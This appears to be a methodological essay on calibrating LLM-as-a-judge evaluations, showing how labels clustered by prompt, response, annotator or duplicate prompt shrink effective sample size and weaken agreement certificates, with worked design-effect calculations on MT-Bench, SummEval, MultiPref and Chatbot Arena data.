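Some prompts are hard to judge. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge two weaker models' answers to ten math questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. One question asked for the total price of ten books, which is $280. GPT-4 got this right when it solved the problem alone, but as a judge it endorsed an answer of $295 and produced a faulty sum to support it.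 Today's judges would rarely fail on arithmetic this simple, but every judge has questions it can't reliably check, and it is likely to misjudge several answers to each of them.

A missing fact has the same effect. A judge that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't check the date in any of the answers. Evaluators often supply a reference answer for this reason, and Zheng and colleagues cut the failures from 14 to 3 by having GPT-4 solve each question separately and then showing its solution to the judge. However, every comparison on a question uses the same reference, so a wrong reference can spoil them all. This remedy may therefore reduce the number of errors but concentrate the remaining ones on fewer questions.

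Ambiguous requests cause disagreement even when the judge knows enough. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked several models to recommend car dealers in Warsaw, and some of the results came from Warsaw, Indiana. If the judge assumes the Polish city and the annotator assumes the American one, they will disagree about many answers.

Abstention does not fully solve the problem, because judges are not always unsure about these prompts. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, reversing the order of two answers left the verdict unchanged 86% of the time on math and coding questions, but only 36% of the time on humanities questions. They note, however, that the confident math verdicts were often wrong. Abstaining based on a confidence score that compares the two orders, as SCOPE's does, would therefore tend to remove the humanities questions and keep clusters of confident errors in math.

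### What common calibration sets contain

Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories. Six models answered every question, so each question has fifteen possible pairs of answers at each turn. The 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students, each judged at least twenty randomly chosen questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. For each pair of conversations, they voted on the first turn and then on the second. Some comparisons also received several votes, so the 1,343 first-turn votes that Zheng and colleagues compared with GPT-4's verdicts cover only 821 distinct comparisons.

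Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, count 1,814 distinct comparisons with human votes in MT-Bench, or about 23 per question. As a round illustration, suppose an evaluator has 2,000 items over the 80 questions, an average of 25 each, and the disagreement indicators within a question have a correlation of ρ = 0.1. Then

design effect = 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4

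effective sample size = 2,000/3.4 ≈ 590

The value of ρ is a modest assumption, but it makes the effective sample size 70% smaller than the apparent one. The same calculation for the 1,814 actual comparisons gives an effective sample size of about 570.

MT-Bench labels are clustered by model as well as by question. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models of very different quality. A certificate meant to cover future models therefore rests on a sample of only six models, however many questions they answered. Chatbot Arena users, by contrast, write their own questions. Zheng and colleagues' sample of about 3,000 Arena votes came from 2,114 IP addresses, and most votes probably have their own prompt, although different users can send the same one.

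SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, has more outputs per prompt than MT-Bench. Gupta and Kumar (2026) describe it in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* as 100 articles, each summarized by 16 systems. Three annotators rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Averaging over the annotators leaves 6,400 scores, 64 for each article.

Gupta and Kumar had four AI judges compare the summaries from eight of the systems on 30 of the articles, and looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any ranking a person could give must contradict at least one verdict in a cycle. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three. When Mistral Small compared the summaries for coherence, half the articles produced no cycles, but one article produced cycles in 17 of its 56 groups, while coin tosses would produce 14 on average. An average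 cycle rate of 4% hides how much the judge's consistency varied between articles.

They also argue that some documents are inherently hard to judge, because different judges tend to return wide prediction sets (ranges of plausible human scores) for the same documents. This evidence is weaker, since the judges may agree on width only because they give similar scores. Once the method has fixed its threshold, the width of a set depends only on that judge's score, and scores near the ends of the scale give narrower sets.

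RewardBench is another set of comparisons that researchers use to test judges. Each row has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Wang and colleagues count 2,985 rows, but this is only an upper limit on the number of separate problems. A coding test, for example, may pose one problem in several programming languages. The prompts then differ in wording, but a judge that misunderstands the problem may err in every language. Evaluators should count distinct problems within each subset, because comparing prompt texts would miss this kind of reuse.

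RM-Bench, a related test, lists several preferred and several rejected responses for each prompt. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned it into 387 pairs by matching the first preferred response with the first rejected one, the second with the second, and so on. No two pairs share a listed response, but pairs from the same entry share a prompt.

### Comparisons that share a response

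Pairs that share a response are more closely related than pairs that share only a prompt. Suppose response A contains a mistake that people notice and the judge misses. The judge will rate A too highly against every other response, even if the prompt is otherwise easy.

For example, suppose six models answer each of 80 prompts, and people and the judge compare all fifteen pairs. On 45% of the prompts, the weakest answer contains such a mistake, and the judge ranks it first. The judge agrees with people about everything else. It therefore disagrees on five comparisons for each affected prompt and on none for the others, which gives an overall disagreement rate of 0.45 × 5/15 = 15%. The number of disagreements per prompt has variance

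25 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 6.19

while the binomial formula assumes

15 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 1.91

The design effect is 3.2, so the 1,200 comparisons are worth about 370 independent ones.

The evaluator could have achieved the same precision with 240 labels. Six answers can be split into three pairs with no answer in common, and exactly one of those pairs includes the weakest answer. On an affected prompt, the judge disagrees with people on one pair in three, the same rate as among all fifteen pairs. The other twelve comparisons therefore add nothing. Real errors are less regular, so additional comparisons would usually add some information, but much less than in proportion to their number.

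When people compare all pairs of r responses to a prompt, each comparison shares a response with 2(r − 2) others. It shares only the prompt with another (r − 2)(r − 3)/2. If the average correlation is ρ_s for comparisons that share a response and ρ_p for those that share only the prompt, then

design effect = 1 + 2(r − 2)ρ_s + [(r − 2)(r − 3)/2]ρ_p

When all 15 pairs of six responses are compared, each comparison shares a response with eight others and only the prompt with the remaining six. If both correlations are 0.1, the design effect is 2.4, and 1,200 comparisons carry as much information as 500 independent ones. If ρ_s, the correlation between comparisons that share a response, is 0.3 instead, the design effect is 4.0 and the equivalent number falls to 300.

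A shared response can also make errors offset each other. Suppose people rank A above B above C, and the judge puts them in a random but consistent order. Its disagreements on A–B and A–C have a correlation of 1/3, because placing A too low can make both verdicts wrong. Its disagreements on A–B and B–C have a correlation of −1/3, because placing B first makes the verdict on A–B wrong but the verdict on B–C right. The average correlation over the three pairs of comparisons is 1/9. With six responses, this correlation alone produces a design effect of 1 + 8/9, or about 1.9, even if all prompts are equally difficult. A judge that ranks at random would not be certified, but a better judge that keeps a consistent order also produces related errors.

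### Measured correlations

Żatuchin asked four models to recommend an estate agent, a car dealer or an insurance broker, running each of 120 prompts five times per model, and recorded whether each response named an individual professional. The correlation in this outcome among the twenty responses to the same prompt was 0.258. This gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 responses have an effective sample size of 407.

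The correlation varied greatly within the study. Żatuchin reports design effects of 2.31 for the Polish prompts and 8.86 for the Baltic ones. With twenty responses per prompt, these imply correlations of about 0.07 and 0.41. An evaluator who used the Polish value for the Baltic prompts would have overestimated the effective sample size almost fourfold.

Ignoring the clusters would also have changed one of Żatuchin's conclusions. On nine pairs of translated prompts, models named someone in 37% of responses to the English versions and 16% to the local-language versions. A test that treats the 360 responses as independent gives a p-value of 0.000007, but correcting for clustering raises it to 0.074.

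Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether responses matched a reference answer. Each model gave ten verdicts per response under each of three prompt conditions. On the part of the benchmark split evenly between correct and incorrect responses, the correlation between verdicts on the same response ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, making ten verdicts equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Zhang and Martinez calculate that, for the model with the least correlated verdicts under the standard prompt, even unlimited repetition would be equivalent to fewer than two independent verdicts.

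They also tested whether the judges' own difficulty ratings could explain why errors recurred on some responses. Accounting for the ratings removed less than 15% of the excess variance for four of the six models with usable data, and at most 35% for any of them. This suggests that evaluators can't assume a judge's difficulty ratings capture what its errors have in common.

Neither study measures how judge–human disagreements cluster across different outputs for the same prompt. Żatuchin measures what a response contains, and no judge or annotator rates its quality. Zhang and Martinez come closer. They computed the correlation separately for responses that people had labeled correct and incorrect, so it describes errors against human labels, but these are repeated errors on one response. A judge would probably err less consistently across different responses to a prompt, so 0.50 is not a sensible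 default for prompt-level ρ.

The published MT-Bench figures allow a rough calculation for disagreements with people, although only for repeated votes on the same comparison. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time on the first turn, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. When the judge's verdict is fixed and there are only two choices, two disagreement indicators differ exactly when the two people vote differently, which happened 19% of the time. Independent indicators with a 15% disagreement rate would differ 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of the time. The correlation is therefore about

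1 − 0.19/0.255 ≈ 0.25

The two agreement rates come from overlapping but different sets of votes, so this is only an approximation. Since the average first-turn comparison has about 1.6 votes, repeated voting alone would give a design effect of roughly 1.2. Correlation among the many different comparisons on each question could increase it far more, but these figures do not measure that correlation.

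### Rubrics and labels nested in responses

Rubric grading produces many labels from a single response, because the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion in the rubric, such as following the requested format or acknowledging the user's worry. If the judge misreads the response, it may get several criteria wrong.

Pan and colleagues developed a method that gives less weight to uncertain verdicts in the total score. The judge receives each criterion in six wordings, and the method averages the six verdicts. It then uses labeled calibration data to turn this average into a weight. They prove that the probability of a verdict being correct and still receiving a weight of α or less is at most α. The proof assumes that combinations of prompt, response and criterion are exchangeable with one another.

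The calibration data contain about 2,000 criterion labels from 200 prompts, roughly ten per prompt. Pan and colleagues sampled prompts from many domains and argue that this breadth makes it reasonable to assume exchangeability. Breadth helps the calibration data resemble future data, but it does not make ten labels that share a prompt exchangeable with a label from a new prompt.

Clustering probably weakens this guarantee only slightly. The guarantee holds on average, so Lee and colleagues' bound for hierarchical data applies if each prompt has the same number of labels and the prompts are exchangeable. With 200 prompts and α = 0.1, clustering can raise the 10% limit by at most 0.9/201, or less than half a percentage point. For a high-probability certificate, however, the same 2,000 labels would be equivalent to only about 540 independent ones at ρ = 0.3.

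The guarantee also covers each criterion separately, but the final score combines all the criteria for a response. If several correct verdicts on one response receive low weights, its score can be badly wrong even though low weights are rare overall.

Labels nested in responses need two correlations. Let ρ_r be the correlation between two criteria for the same response, and let ρ_p now be the correlation between labels on different responses to the same prompt. With c criteria per response and r responses per prompt,

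design effect = 1 + (c − 1)ρ_r + c(r − 1)ρ_p

SummEval has four criteria and sixteen summaries per article. Suppose an evaluator turns its scores into disagreement indicators, with correlations of ρ_r = 0.3 within a summary and ρ_p = 0.1 between summaries of the same article. The design effect is 1 + 0.9 + 6 = 7.9, so the 6,400 scores are equivalent to about 810 independent ones. Most of the loss comes from the weaker correlation, because each score is correlated with only three others from the same summary but with sixty from other summaries of the same article. Combining the four criteria into one label per summary would therefore leave most of the dependence in place.

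### Whether more outputs per prompt are worth labeling

Each additional answer to the same prompt provides some new information, so labeling more of them is worthwhile until the effective sample size nears its limit of K/ρ for K prompts. The table shows how quickly the effective sample size approaches this limit with 80 prompts.

| Labels per prompt | Total labels | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.3 |
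|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 286 | 182 |
| 10 | 800 | 421 | 216 |
| 25 | 2,000 | 588 | 244 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 678 | 255 |
| No limit | No limit | 800 | 267 |

At ρ = 0.1, increasing the labels per prompt from 5 to 25 doubles the effective sample size. Increasing them from 25 to 50 requires another 2,000 labels and adds only 90 effective items. If those 2,000 labels came from 80 new prompts instead, they would add 588.

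New prompts can cost more than new labels, which is the best argument for reusing old ones. Suppose adding a prompt costs as much as c labels. An evaluator with a fixed budget then gets the largest effective sample size by collecting

m = √[c(1 − ρ)/ρ]

labels per prompt. If a prompt costs as much as ten labels, the best number is about nine at ρ = 0.1 and five at ρ = 0.3. Twenty-five labels per prompt would be the best choice at ρ = 0.1 only if a new prompt cost as much as 69 labels. Zheng and colleagues paid $20 for judging twenty two-turn questions, or about 50 cents a vote, so at their rates the prompt would have to cost about $35. A carefully written test question might cost that much, but one sampled from a chatbot's usage logs probably would not.

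Repeated outputs also have uses other than certification. An evaluator needs at least two labels on some prompts to estimate ρ. Shared prompts also make comparisons between models more precise, because every model answers the same hard questions. Żatuchin therefore compared the four models within each prompt and did not widen the uncertainty for clustering.

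## Many labels from the same annotator

An evaluator can write a new prompt for every calibration item and still hire only a few people to label the items. If one person labels a hundred items, that person's habits affect all hundred labels, whatever the prompts are about.

### How personal habits recur

A judge's preferences stay the same whoever does the labeling, so how often it disagrees with an annotator depends on how much their preferences differ. For example, a judge that prefers the more detailed of two correct answers will mostly agree with annotators who like detail, but it will disagree with an annotator who likes brevity on many comparisons where one answer is much longer than the other.

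Tastes of this kind are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two collections of human preferences: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of answers and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. They read samples of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, formatting to 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

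People also interpret the same guidelines differently. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) profiles an annotator who read texts literally, avoided firm verdicts and often chose "Neutral" where the context suggested a stronger label. A judge that accepts what a text implies would repeatedly disagree with this person.

An annotator's strictness matters more when they grade one answer at a time, for example by deciding whether it meets a criterion in a rubric, than when they compare two answers. In a pairwise comparison, a strict annotator may think less of both answers and still prefer the same one as a lenient annotator would. HelpSteer2 is an intermediate case, because annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between two scores as the preference. An annotator who gives almost everything a 3 will produce many ties.

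Dismissing a few careless annotators would probably not solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, relative to a random baseline for that annotator. Most were more consistent than their baseline, and consistency varied gradually across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones.

Large differences between annotators don't necessarily make one annotator's labels correlated across items. That depends on whether the annotator differs from others in the same direction each time. In MultiPref, annotators rated answers overall and on separate criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied to the criterion ratings the rule that an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The winner contradicted an annotator's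 overall choice in 0.6% of cases when the rule used that annotator's own ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average ratings of the other people who had judged the same pair. People therefore see the same answers very differently, but this experiment doesn't measure whether each person differs from others in a consistent direction.

No known study reports the intraclass correlation of judge–human disagreements within annotators. A rough guess is possible from Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, who estimated how reliably each MultiPref annotator matched an inferred true preference. Most of the scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.646. If that range spans about four standard deviations, one standard deviation is 0.075, and

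ρ ≈ 0.075²/(0.646 × 0.354) ≈ 0.025

Some of the spread must be estimation error, since some people labeled very few items. The scores also do not involve a judge. The calculation therefore shows only that a value of about 0.02 is plausible.

### Why a correlation of 0.02 matters

A correlation as small as 0.02 corresponds to noticeable differences between annotators. If a judge disagrees with annotators on 15% of items overall, ρ = 0.02 means its disagreement rates with individual annotators have a standard deviation of five percentage points. It might disagree with one person on 10% of items and with another on 20%.

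Suppose five annotators label 100 items each, all with different prompts, and the correlation between labels from the same annotator is 0.02. Each label shares its annotator with 99 others, so the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, and the 500 labels have an effective sample size of about 168. With five annotators, the effective sample size can't exceed 5/0.02 = 250, however many items they label. Spreading the same 500 labels over fifteen people would raise it to about 304, and fifty people would raise it to about 424.

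With 500 decided items, a target of 85% and δ = 0.1, the binomial test allows up to 64 disagreements. A judge whose true agreement is exactly 85% passes about 9% of the time if the labels are independent. If the labels come from five annotators with ρ = 0.02, the judge passes about 22% of the time, according to a normal approximation.

Asking the same five people for more labels makes this worse. With 2,000 labels, the effective sample size rises only from 168 to 223, but the binomial formula narrows its margin as if all 2,000 were independent. The same judge now passes about a third of the time. If an evaluator responded to doubts about a certificate by collecting more labels from the same people, the new certificate would look more precise but be more likely to be false.

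### Labels per person in three datasets

MultiPref's 189 annotators labeled about 225 examples each, according to Zhang and colleagues. That is more than twice as many as in the five-annotator example, but a calibration set usually contains only a small part of the dataset. In a random draw of 500 labels, each label shares its annotator with 499/189, or about 2.6, of the others on average. At ρ = 0.02, the design effect is about 1.05 and the loss is about 5%. Dividing the 500 labels equally among the 189 people would reduce the loss to about 3%, but a random draw gives some people more labels than others.

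HelpSteer2 had roughly 1,000 annotators with about 75 examples each. Chatbot Arena is an even more favorable case, with 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, or 2.7 per user (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The paper also lists a dataset at the other extreme, Anthropic's HH collection of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, in which 143 people account for 338,704 conversations.

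| Source of 500 labels | People in the source | Labels per person in the source | Other labels by the same person among the 500 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five annotators | 5 | 100 | 99 | 168 |
| Anthropic HH | 143 | 2,369 | 3.5 | 467 |
| MultiPref | 189 | 225 | 2.6 | 475 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 | 75 | 0.5 | 495 |
| Chatbot Arena | 90,051 | 2.7 | almost none | 500 |

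For a small random sample, the number of annotators in the source dataset matters far more than the number of labels each has supplied. When the evaluator uses the whole dataset, the number of labels per annotator matters too. At ρ = 0.02, all of MultiPref's roughly 42,000 labels would carry only as much information as about 7,700 independent ones.

The table assumes that everyone in a source labeled equally often, which is rarely true. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), which labeled Icelandic blog comments, 170 annotators supplied an average of 113.7 labels each, but the median was only 27.5, so a minority supplied most of the labels. If the standard deviation of labels per person in MultiPref were as large as the mean, the expected loss in a random draw of 500 would be about 10% instead of 5%. Sources also differ on how many annotators MultiPref had. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives 227, which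 would lower the 5% to about 4%.

How the evaluator draws the sample matters more than either of these details. Five hundred consecutive rows from a file sorted by annotator could come from three people. Some researchers also have good reasons to keep each person's labels together. The training method in *ResponseRank* compares labels within annotators, and the paper warns that drawing comparisons uniformly could leave only one or a few per person. For a calibration set, however, the evaluator wants labels spread across people in this way.

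### When every label has a prompt and an annotator

Each MultiPref label belongs to two clusters, one for its prompt and one for its annotator. The dataset has 5,323 distinct prompts, most annotators worked on many of them, and several people judged each pair of answers. Two labels can therefore be related because they share a prompt, an annotator, or both, a structure statisticians call crossed. In Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts, so treating each user as a cluster accounts for most of both kinds of dependence.

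To estimate the variance of k, the number of disagreements, in crossed data, the evaluator subtracts the overall disagreement rate from each disagreement indicator. The result is the item's deviation. The evaluator then adds up the deviations within each prompt, squares each total and sums the squares. This gives V_prompt. The same calculation by annotator gives V_annotator, and the same calculation for each combination of prompt and annotator gives V_both. The two-way clustered variance is

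Var(k) ≈ V_prompt + V_annotator − V_both

The subtraction prevents double counting. V_prompt includes every pair of items with the same prompt, and V_annotator includes every pair with the same annotator. Pairs that share both, including each item paired with itself, appear in both terms. The formula assumes that items sharing neither a prompt nor an annotator are independent.

Suppose five annotators each label one comparison for each of 100 prompts, always a different comparison from those the others receive. The judge disagrees with them on 8, 12, 15, 18 and 22 items, 75 in total. The expected number for each annotator is 15, so

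V_annotator = 7² + 3² + 0² + 3² + 7² = 116

Suppose also that 54 prompts have no disagreements, 23 have one, 17 have two and 6 have three. With an expected number of 0.75 per prompt, V_prompt is 88.75. Each combination of prompt and annotator occurs once, so V_both is just the binomial variance, 500 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 63.75. The total is

116 + 88.75 − 63.75 = 141

which is 2.2 times the binomial variance. Correcting for prompts alone would have given a factor of only 1.4.

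This estimate is unreliable with only five annotators, because V_annotator is a sum of just five squared numbers. If the judge had happened to disagree with each person on exactly 15 items, V_annotator would be zero and the total would be 25, far below the binomial variance. The formula can even give a negative result. A low or negative value is not evidence that the labels are better than independent ones.

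If the correlations were known, the design effect could be calculated directly. When each combination of prompt and annotator occurs at most once, and every prompt has m_p labels and every annotator m_a, it is

1 + (m_p − 1)ρ_p + (m_a − 1)ρ_a

where ρ_p is the correlation between labels that share only a prompt and ρ_a the correlation between labels that share only an annotator. With K_p prompts, K_a annotators and n labels, the variance of the observed disagreement rate is therefore R(1 − R) multiplied by

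ρ_p/K_p + ρ_a/K_a + (1 − ρ_p − ρ_a)/n

With 100 prompts, five annotators, ρ_p = 0.1 and ρ_a = 0.02, the three terms are 0.0010, 0.0040 and 0.0018. The annotators contribute four times as much uncertainty as the prompts, even though ρ_a is a fifth of ρ_p, because there are only five annotators. The effective sample size is 148. Adding prompts would shrink the first and last terms, but the middle one would stay at 0.0040 unless the evaluator also added annotators.

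Resampling can account for both sources of dependence in MultiPref. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan and colleagues resampled annotators and prompts jointly to measure the uncertainty of their results, instead of treating the dataset's 41,844 annotations as separate observations. This requires annotator identities. Jha (2026) reports in *Whose Gold?* that HelpSteer2 comes without them, so anyone who uses that release has to assume a value of ρ_a.

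### What a majority vote removes

Evaluators often ask several people to label each item and take the majority choice. This works well when people make accidental errors independently. If each person clicks the wrong answer 10% of the time, a majority vote of three people is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 0.9% of the time.

Voting is much less effective against tastes that many people share. Suppose 30% of people prefer short answers, while the judge and everyone else prefer long ones. A single random annotator has a 30% chance of preferring short answers. People with that preference form a majority in 22% of random panels of three and 16% of random panels of five. In those panels, they outvote the others on every comparison decided by length, so the judge disagrees with the panel's label on all of those comparisons.

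If the same panel labels the whole calibration set, the set contains one cluster, however many people voted on each item. SummEval's 6,400 scores all come from the same three experts. As a rough guide, averaging three people's disagreement rates divides the variance between people by three. If voting reduced ρ by the same factor, ρ would fall from 0.02 to about 0.007, and one panel's effective sample size could never exceed 150. Three annotators working separately have the same limit (3/0.02), so voting would not raise it, although it does make each label less noisy.

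A rotating panel avoids much of this problem. If a different group from a large pool labels each item, a group with unusual tastes affects only a few items. The evaluator pays for the same number of votes either way, but training a larger pool costs more.

### This panel, or people in general?

All these corrections assume that the annotators are a sample of the people whose agreement matters. If only this particular panel's agreement matters, the annotators are fixed, like a list of prompts that will be reused. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a judge agrees with the three doctors who set the hospital's guidelines and will keep deciding disputed cases. If each doctor has the same share of items in the calibration set as in future use, the analysis needs no correction for annotators, though it may still need one for prompts.

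This argument is sound when the panel defines the standard, but researchers often use a panel of three and then draw conclusions about people in general. For *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), three graduate students labeled 120 answers, and the researchers concluded that their AI judge was reliable. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) also used three graduate students, all in natural language processing, to check a judge on 146 questions.

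Both used the procedure from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. The test requires at least three annotators, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or the excluded person comes closer to the remaining annotators. A paired t-test over the items then determines whether the model does at least as well as that person, with an allowance of 0.1 to 0.2 because models are cheaper. After correcting for the number of tests, the researcher computes the winning rate, the share of annotators the model beats. The model passes if this rate is at least one half.

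Calderon and colleagues introduce the winning rate as a way to generalize from individual annotators to any annotator. The t-tests treat the items as a sample, but the procedure doesn't treat the annotators as one, so the winning rate has no margin of error for the choice of annotators. With three annotators, the winning rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In the concept-erasure study it was 0.67, so the judge beat two of the three students and would have failed if it had beaten only one.

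A simplified calculation shows how much the choice of annotators can matter. Suppose a judge would beat only 40% of the people one might hire, so it should fail, and suppose the test always correctly identifies which annotators the judge beats. If each win is independent of the others, the judge still passes 35% of the time with three random annotators, by beating at least two of them. The chance of passing is 23% with thirteen annotators and 10% with fifty. Adding more items would not change these figures, because the calculation already assumes that every comparison is correct. In the real test, wins are not independent, because each annotator is also part of the standard for the others.

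Calderon and colleagues recommend expert annotators where possible, ask researchers to describe the annotators in detail, and note that a larger group reduces the influence of individual biases. Their results vary widely between tasks. None of the six models passed on MT-Bench, where three experts had labeled 120 items, but all six passed on one of the restaurant-review sets. These results do not separate the effect of the annotators from that of the task.

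The test's design also discourages researchers from hiring more annotators. The t-test needs at least 30 items per annotator. When there are fewer, Calderon and colleagues recommend using a different test or, preferably, collecting more labels. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each, which is a good design for learning about people in general. But the separate tests for each person had so little statistical power that the researchers reported an average over all annotators instead of the winning rate.

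*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version of the test, written by a team that includes all three creators of the original. It removes this obstacle by allowing the annotators to differ from item to item. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of the items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. Across 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed in the default setting.

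The new test never uses the annotators' identities, so it cannot measure how much its result would change with different annotators. Omar and colleagues resample the items but not the annotators, and describe the result as relative to the observed human pool. In simulations, they varied the number of items each person labels from one to all of them and found little change in the pass rates. This isn't reassuring, because in the basic setup the simulated people all have the same error rate and make the same kinds of errors, so it makes no difference who labels what. A separate simulation gave each person a bias toward certain labels, and the new test still outperformed the older ones, but that comparison doesn't show how its result varies from one group of people to the next.

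*Whose Gold?* directly tests how labels differ when the annotators change. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each MultiPref comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the experts and the crowd gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These comparisons are probably easier than the rest, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

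Jha then had three AI judges label a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts'. On items where the judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders, the gaps were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. A second way of combining the two orders gave smaller gaps of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, two of which were not clearly different from zero. The direction was the same every time, but the size of the gap is uncertain with three judges and one dataset.

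Even the smaller gaps are about as large as the three-point margin that the binomial certificate allows for sampling error on 300 items. A judge certified against crowdworkers' labels could therefore miss the same target against experts' labels, even though the certificate was correct for the people who supplied the labels. An evaluator who adopts the fixed-panel reading has to accept this limit.

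The gap between the two groups is too small to account for a correlation of 0.02 by itself. If half the labels come from each group and the judge's agreement differs by 6.9 points, the gap adds only about 0.005 to ρ when agreement is near 50%, as it was in Jha's data. Any remaining correlation would have to come from differences between individuals within each group. Jha found that the two experts on a comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time, but this figure, like the one from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, reflects both lasting personal habits and one-off differences of opinion. Separating them requires measuring how often each person disagrees with the judge over many items, for enough people to see how much those rates vary.

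## Duplicated and near-duplicated prompts

A calibration file usually records who labeled each item and, if the prompts came from a fixed list, which prompt it used, but it rarely records when two different users typed the same question. If their items have different IDs, an evaluator will count them as separate prompts, even though a judge that misreads the question may be wrong about both.

Exact duplicates have the same text, except possibly for capitalization and spacing. Paraphrases ask for the same thing in different words. Filled-in templates share a block of instructions and differ only in what the user inserts, such as the product name in a request for an advertisement. These repeats are unplanned, unlike the multiple outputs an evaluator deliberately collects for one prompt, so the evaluator has to find the clusters before correcting for them.

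Items with the same prompt can still differ. Two Chatbot Arena users who type the same prompt usually see answers from different models, so the judge may be right about one pair of answers and wrong about the other. People can also label identical texts differently. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined 20 social-media datasets in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* and found, for example, two copies of a tweet about Donald Trump, one labeled "Neutral" and the other "Against". A judge that gives both copies the same verdict must disagree with one of the labels. The correlation ρ between disagreement indicators can therefore be well below 1 even when the prompts match exactly.

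It can also be well above zero when the votes look random. If every model answers "hello" in nearly the same way, people may choose almost at random, and the judge will disagree with about half of their votes. That is far above an overall disagreement rate of 15%, so a calibration set with too many greetings will make the judge look worse than it is.

### Finding the clusters

String matching finds exact duplicates but misses texts with small differences. In a collection of 16,909 tweets, Mu and colleagues found that 99.7% were distinct. Replacing user names and links with placeholders lowered this to 98.0%, and removing tweets that were only a few edits apart lowered it to 79.0%. Because the tweets were short, some that were a few edits apart may have differed in meaning.

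Paraphrases can have few words in common, so evaluators look for them with text embeddings. A model turns each prompt into a vector, and two vectors that point in nearly the same direction have a cosine similarity close to 1. The evaluator must choose a cutoff above which two prompts count as the same. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that 7.3% of the prompts their models received from Chatbot Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. When they also counted prompts with a similarity above 0.95, the figure was 9%.

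Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* used a similarity cutoff of 0.7, chosen by reading examples, and found that about 25% of each day's prompts resembled one from an earlier day. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different embedding models and Arena searched all earlier days in its data. Since similarity scores depend on the embedding model, an evaluator who changes the model should read examples again to choose a new cutoff.

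Embeddings can miss templates. If users paste long documents after a short instruction, the embedding may mostly reflect the documents. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore counted seven-word sequences in the opening prompts of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and inspected the most frequent ones by hand.

Even after a cutoff is chosen, the clusters depend on how similar pairs are linked. Prompt A may be similar enough to B, and B to C, while A and C fall below the cutoff. Linking every similar pair puts all three in one cluster, and in a large file such chains can join unrelated prompts. A sensible check is to calculate the effective sample size at several cutoffs, because the choice of cutoff matters little if the judge passes at all of them.

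### How often prompts repeat

Singh and colleagues report that Arena removes duplicates from the data it releases, so they used the raw requests that Chatbot Arena sent to their own company's models. They analyzed 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. De-duplication removed 20.14% of the prompts on average and 26.5% in March. One company receives only part of Arena's traffic, so the full log could contain more repeats. Some requests may not have led to votes, so the duplicate rate among votes could differ.

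Arena examined 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. About 2.1% of the prompts were some version of "hi", in various languages. Others were popular tests, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", and these became more common when a new model came out. Many repeats came from one person asking the same question several times on the same day, each time with a new pair of models.

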